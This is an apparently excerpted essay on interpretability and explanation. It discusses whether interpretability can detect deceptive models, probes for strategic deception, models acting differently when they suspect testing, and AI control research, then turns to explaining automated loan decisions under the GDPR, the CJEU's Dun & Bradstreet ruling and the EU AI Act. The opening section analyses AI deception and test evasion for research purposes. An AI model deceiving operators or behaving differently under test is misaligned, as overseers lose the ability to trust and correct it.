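This is a clever idea, but current tools are far from making it practical, since an autoencoder's errors at just one place in GPT-4 badly harmed the model's predictions. Another commenter said that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of even the small parts of models they address. The part that seems understood could also mislead, because the exact strength of a feature may carry information that its label doesn't mention, and many rules that each make sense might combine to produce unexpected results.

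A different reply is that behavioural tests cannot distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one that gives the same answers in every test. Two models that behaved identically on every possible input would be equally safe, but no set of tests covers every input. This is a good argument for examining a model's internal workings, though it doesn't show that current methods would recognise the dangerous model.

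One commenter suggested that researchers only need to find out whether deception is rising or falling from one generation of models to the next, which wouldn't require listing everything a model does. But measured deception could also fall because newer models hide it better. Another commenter pointed to a simple probe from Apollo Research that detected strategic deception with 95% to 99% accuracy. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs to new generations of models.

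### What each view would count as success

The four views about complete explanation lead to different goals for research, although someone could reasonably pursue more than one.

| View | Goal | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Part of intelligence is beyond explanation | Test behaviour and restrict what the system can do | The system does no serious harm, even if nobody knows how it works |
| An understandable explanation leaves something out | Limit the effects of what is left out, or build simpler models | The omitted part provably or very probably cannot cause serious harm |
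| Mechanisms can be recovered in full | Reverse-engineer the whole network | The explanation can replace the network without changing what it does |
| Every explanation selects | Answer targeted questions | The answers predict new behaviour, and audits find planted faults at a known rate |

Complete reverse engineering is the most direct way to rule out a hidden mechanism, provided that people or trustworthy tools can check the explanation. But it can give this assurance only when it is nearly finished, since the last few per cent of the system to be explained could contain that mechanism. Until then, its discoveries help auditors in the same way as discoveries from research that never aimed to be complete.

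Research that targets specific problems can succeed long before a model is fully explained. Finding the faulty training data behind Opus 4.6's replies in Russian was a success of this kind, even though nobody had explained the rest of the model. Researchers doing this work need better measurements of what their methods miss before they can draw any conclusions about models that pass an audit. Exercises that mix harmless models with harmful ones would help, because auditors would have to decide whether there was anything to find.

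Building models that are easier to explain could appeal to people who hold the second or third view. Someone who thinks the obstacle is the length of an accurate explanation can try to simplify the system, while someone who hopes to recover every mechanism gets an easier network to work on. The approach would succeed if it produced a model that people can explain well enough to trust and that is still capable enough to use. OpenAI's sparse models are only partly readable and are too inefficient to compete with ordinary ones. A developer might accept a weaker model for a task where mistakes could do serious harm, but a competitor might not.

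People can choose to test behaviour rather than explain it without believing that intelligence is inscrutable. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 essay, argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it, especially detecting deception. The results of AuditBench partly support this. Nanda lists several ways to make behavioural tests harder to fool, such as editing a model's chain of thought so that the model seems to have concluded it isn't being tested, or questioning many copies separately and looking for inconsistencies. Barez and colleagues respond that standard behavioural methods are not robust against sophisticated deception. In practice the two approaches overlap, since researchers have already used interpretability to find out when a model suspects it is being tested.

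Research on AI control goes further and usually assumes that the model may be trying to deceive its operators and that nobody can read its reasoning. It tries to show that the model could not cause a disaster even if it tried. This can rule out some kinds of harm without explaining the model, but it depends on knowing what the model is capable of, which is becoming harder to establish. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that its assessments of its models' capabilities increasingly rely on subjective judgment, partly because Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of its most objective tests.

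## What explanation is owed when a system decides about a person

When a bank's program refuses a loan application, the applicant wants to know why, whether the program had her details right and whether she can get the decision changed. She has little use for an audit of everything the program might do. In the past she would have asked a loan officer these questions. Philosophers disagree about whether the bank owes her a better answer now that it uses a program.

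### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics often ask too much of algorithms. They review evidence that human decisions are often far from transparent, and conclude that AI does little worse in some respects and better in others. They suspect that people expect so much of machines because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. They think it is usually enough to justify a decision with the kind of reasons people give one another, without describing the system's inner architecture.

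Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects this argument and sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Opaque AI systems are no less transparent than the people who make such decisions.
2. If that is true, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. So the worry is a mistake.

The experiments with stockings and swapped photographs support the first step, because they suggest that a loan officer may sincerely give a reason that had nothing to do with the refusal. The British Psychological Society also describes work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people object to unexplained algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

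But how transparent a decision-maker is depends on who is asking. An engineer can rerun the bank's program with one entry changed, which nobody can do with a loan officer. The applicant can't rerun the program, but she can ask an officer a follow-up question, and she knows from experience which mistakes to expect from people. She would probably never guess that a network answers questions about curtains by looking for a bed. The first step may be true for the engineer but not for the applicant.

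The second step is weaker. If loan officers and programs both explain their decisions badly, a regulator could reasonably ask both for better explanations. People already do this where a lot is at stake, for example by expecting judges to give reasons for their judgments.

Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) went further and defended a double standard. It gives two arguments for the double standard and identifies two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people. In lending, the case for a higher standard can rest on the large number of people one program affects and the low cost to a bank of testing it.

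Suppose a bank has 200 officers who each decide 500 applications a year, and one of them distrusts people who have recently changed jobs. If he wrongly refuses 5% of his applicants for this reason, he harms 25 people, some of whom a colleague would have approved. A program with the same fault that decides all 100,000 applications wrongly refuses 5,000 people, and they get the same answer at every branch. The officers may make more mistakes in total, but an applicant has some chance of avoiding any particular one by getting a different officer. Finding a fault in the program is therefore worth more effort than finding the same fault in one officer.

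The bank can also explain the program's decisions more easily and reliably than a person's, because it can change an entry and see whether the decision changes. This is a reason to expect a more exact explanation from the program, just as customers expect an exact receipt from a till but accept a shopkeeper's rough memory of what they bought last week.

Neither consideration justifies demanding an account of every weight in a network, and Zerilli and colleagues are right that nobody asks a loan officer about neurons. The bank can fairly be expected to give ordinary reasons for a decision and check them against how the program behaves. Loan officers can't test their own reasons this way, but a bank that can run the test should still do so.

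### Dennett's condition

Zerilli and colleagues think it is enough for a system to explain its decisions as well as people do, but Daniel Dennett thought it should do better. If a system can't explain what it is doing better than people can, he told Knight, "then don't trust it". He also said that if people are going to rely on AI, they should get as firm a grip as possible on how and why it gives its answers, and be as cautious about its explanations as they are about one another's, however clever it seems.

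The evidence on human self-knowledge partly supports this condition, because people's explanations of their own behaviour are often wrong. But people also have other grounds for trusting each other. Knight points out that we find ways to judge people intuitively even when they can't truly explain their thinking, and he asks whether we will be able to do this with machines that think differently. A loan officer who keeps giving bad reasons can also lose their job.

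Taken literally, Dennett's condition rules out some very transparent systems. The points program that refused Ana outputs only a number, so it can't explain itself, yet anyone with access to it can explain its decisions exactly. It makes more sense to apply the condition to the best explanation anyone can give of a system. The points program then passes easily. A large network may pass for questions the bank can answer by changing an entry, but fail for questions about how the network combines the entries.

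The condition also has a drawback when a machine is more accurate than people. Suppose Deep Patient predicts an illness more reliably than a doctor does, and neither can explain how they do it. A patient who follows Dennett's advice will disregard the better prediction. Knight wrote that such a tool would ideally give doctors a rationale that reassures them and justifies, for example, a change of prescription. Good results on new patients could provide some of that reassurance.

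A patient and a hospital both want a medical prediction to be right. The interests of a bank and a loan applicant overlap less, because the bank may lose little by refusing someone who would have repaid, while that person can't buy a home. The applicant therefore has more reason than the patient to ask for an explanation she can challenge.

### What European law requires

Knight reported in 2017 that the European Union might soon require companies to explain automated decisions, and he warned that this might be impossible even for apps that recommend songs. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make such decisions if, for example, they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. It must then let the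 person ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. She also has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) clarified what this phrase means. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, an earlier ruling established that a score can count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. A firm that only calculates scores may therefore have to explain them.

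Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. It also gave her a score showing very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that the company's information was false.

An expert whom that court appointed thought CK needed at least the following:

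- the personal data that the company had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value she had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

To let her check all this, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU ruled that a person can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It did not make the list above the standard. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court added that a company must give an explanation even if its system is complicated.

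The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that the Austrian court could accept an account of how far the result would have changed with different data. This is the kind of contrastive explanation that Lewis and Lipton described. If the actual assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described to CK, the company would also have to explain the difference.

The ruling therefore requires a faithful and comprehensible explanation, but not one that covers everything the system does. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU ruled that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access when that would reveal a trade secret.

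Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a further right, which covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems. It can therefore apply even when an employee makes the final decision. The person affected can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes most assessments of people's creditworthiness.

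The Act does not define "main elements". The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation has to enable people to challenge a decision effectively. An explanation that named the main factors but not their effects on the decision would probably fail this test.

It is less clear when people can begin to rely on Article 86. An Austrian government manual, Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), gave the date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) then postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the main rules for high-risk systems. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for credit assessment and other uses on the same list. The European Commission's *Article 86* places the right to an explanation in Chapter IX, which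 the Omnibus did not postpone.

On the plain wording, the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that its program will not count as high-risk until December 2027. The amendments do not settle this.

They also exempt many older systems. The Act will generally cover a high-risk system already in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private bank that keeps its program unchanged might therefore never have to give explanations under Article 86. For now, the GDPR gives someone like Ana a firmer basis for her request. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* noted that these were still under negotiation.

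### Whether the duties demand the impossible

Rao suggested that some regulatory proposals implicitly require the impossible, because an explanation simpler than the system must be wrong for some input. The CJEU's standard does not require a simple explanation that is right for every input. "You would have got the loan if you had not missed any payments" covers one person and one decision, so it can be both short and exactly true.

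Companies may still find the duty hard to meet. If a program uses many entries, the bank can't try every combination of changes. It can truthfully report the changes it has tested, but can't always say it has found the smallest one that would reverse the refusal.

A list of such changes also reveals little about the principles by which a network combines the data. If nobody has worked these out, the bank can't describe them. The court's suggestion about different data implies that a list of changes may sometimes be enough, though the court left that judgment to the Austrian court. If a court did ask for more, the bank could still comply by using a simpler program, though the predictions might be less accurate.

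### From explanation to appeal

Ana needed 50 points for the program to approve her loan, and it gave her 30. It gave her 85 points for her income and deducted 20 for her district, a deduction that the earlier answers about her loan left out. A sufficient explanation could fit on one page. Among other things, the bank would tell her that a program had made the decision, how many points she needed, and how to ask for a review by an employee.

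| Information used | Points | Change that would have led to approval | What Ana can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 85 | An income worth 105 points | Her payslips |
| District | −20 | An address in a district with no deduction | Whether the bank has the right address |
| Time in job | 5 | As much time in the new job as in the old one | The date she started |
| Missed payments | −20 | No missed payments | Her payment record |
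| Size of loan | −20 | A smaller loan | The amount she asked for |

Each change would have been enough if everything else had stayed the same. The page would omit the program's code, the points for circumstances unlike Ana's, and the past loans the bank used to set its points. It also would not guarantee her a loan next year, because the bank might change the program or her income might fall.

The CJEU requires the company to show which data it used, and this makes misleading omissions less likely. If the bank has to list all the data it used, it has to mention the district, which Ana's comparison with her brother did not reveal.

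Ana might find that the missed payments belong to another customer with the same name. She can send the bank proof, and an employee can correct the entry and run the program again. It now gives her 50 points, and she gets the loan.

Ana might instead doubt the bank's explanation, as CK had reason to doubt Dun & Bradstreet's. She can't run the program herself, so someone with access has to remove the missed payments and confirm that the total rises to 50. If the bank refuses, she may have to go to a data protection authority or a court, which can take years. CK won a decision in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the CJEU ruled more than five years later.

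The decision could also be unfair even if her data and the bank's explanation are both correct. Perhaps Ana missed the payments because she was in hospital. The program has no entry for this, so running it again would not help her, and she would need an employee with the authority to overrule it. To challenge the deduction for her district, she would need two facts that even a perfect explanation of her own refusal would not include: whether people there really repay less often, and whether the deduction mainly affects one ethnic group.

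### Judging a system by its results

Only a study of many applicants could answer those questions. Some people would rely on such studies instead of explanations, including Geoffrey Hinton, who has said that regulators should judge AI systems by how they perform. There are precedents in medicine, such as aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone discovered how it works.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, and 8,000 of them would repay. Loan officers would wrongly refuse 800 of those 8,000, while a program would wrongly refuse 400. The program would also correctly refuse 1,600 of the 2,000 people who would not repay. Halving the number of wrongful refusals is a good reason to use the program.

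But one in five of the people the system refuses would have repaid. Ana can't appeal by saying she has a 20% chance of being one of them, because all 2,000 people could say the same. She needs information about her own case, which the test results don't contain.

Wrongful refusals are also difficult to count. A bank finds out when a borrower fails to repay, but not whether someone it refused would have repaid. To measure this error properly, it would have to lend to some applicants it would normally refuse. Even an accurate total could hide a serious problem, for example if 300 of the 400 people lived in Ana's district.

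Regulators therefore have good reason to require performance tests, which can reveal unfair patterns that no single applicant would notice. The tests can't replace explanations, because even the better program turns down 400 people who would have repaid, and they need to know which entry or rule to challenge.
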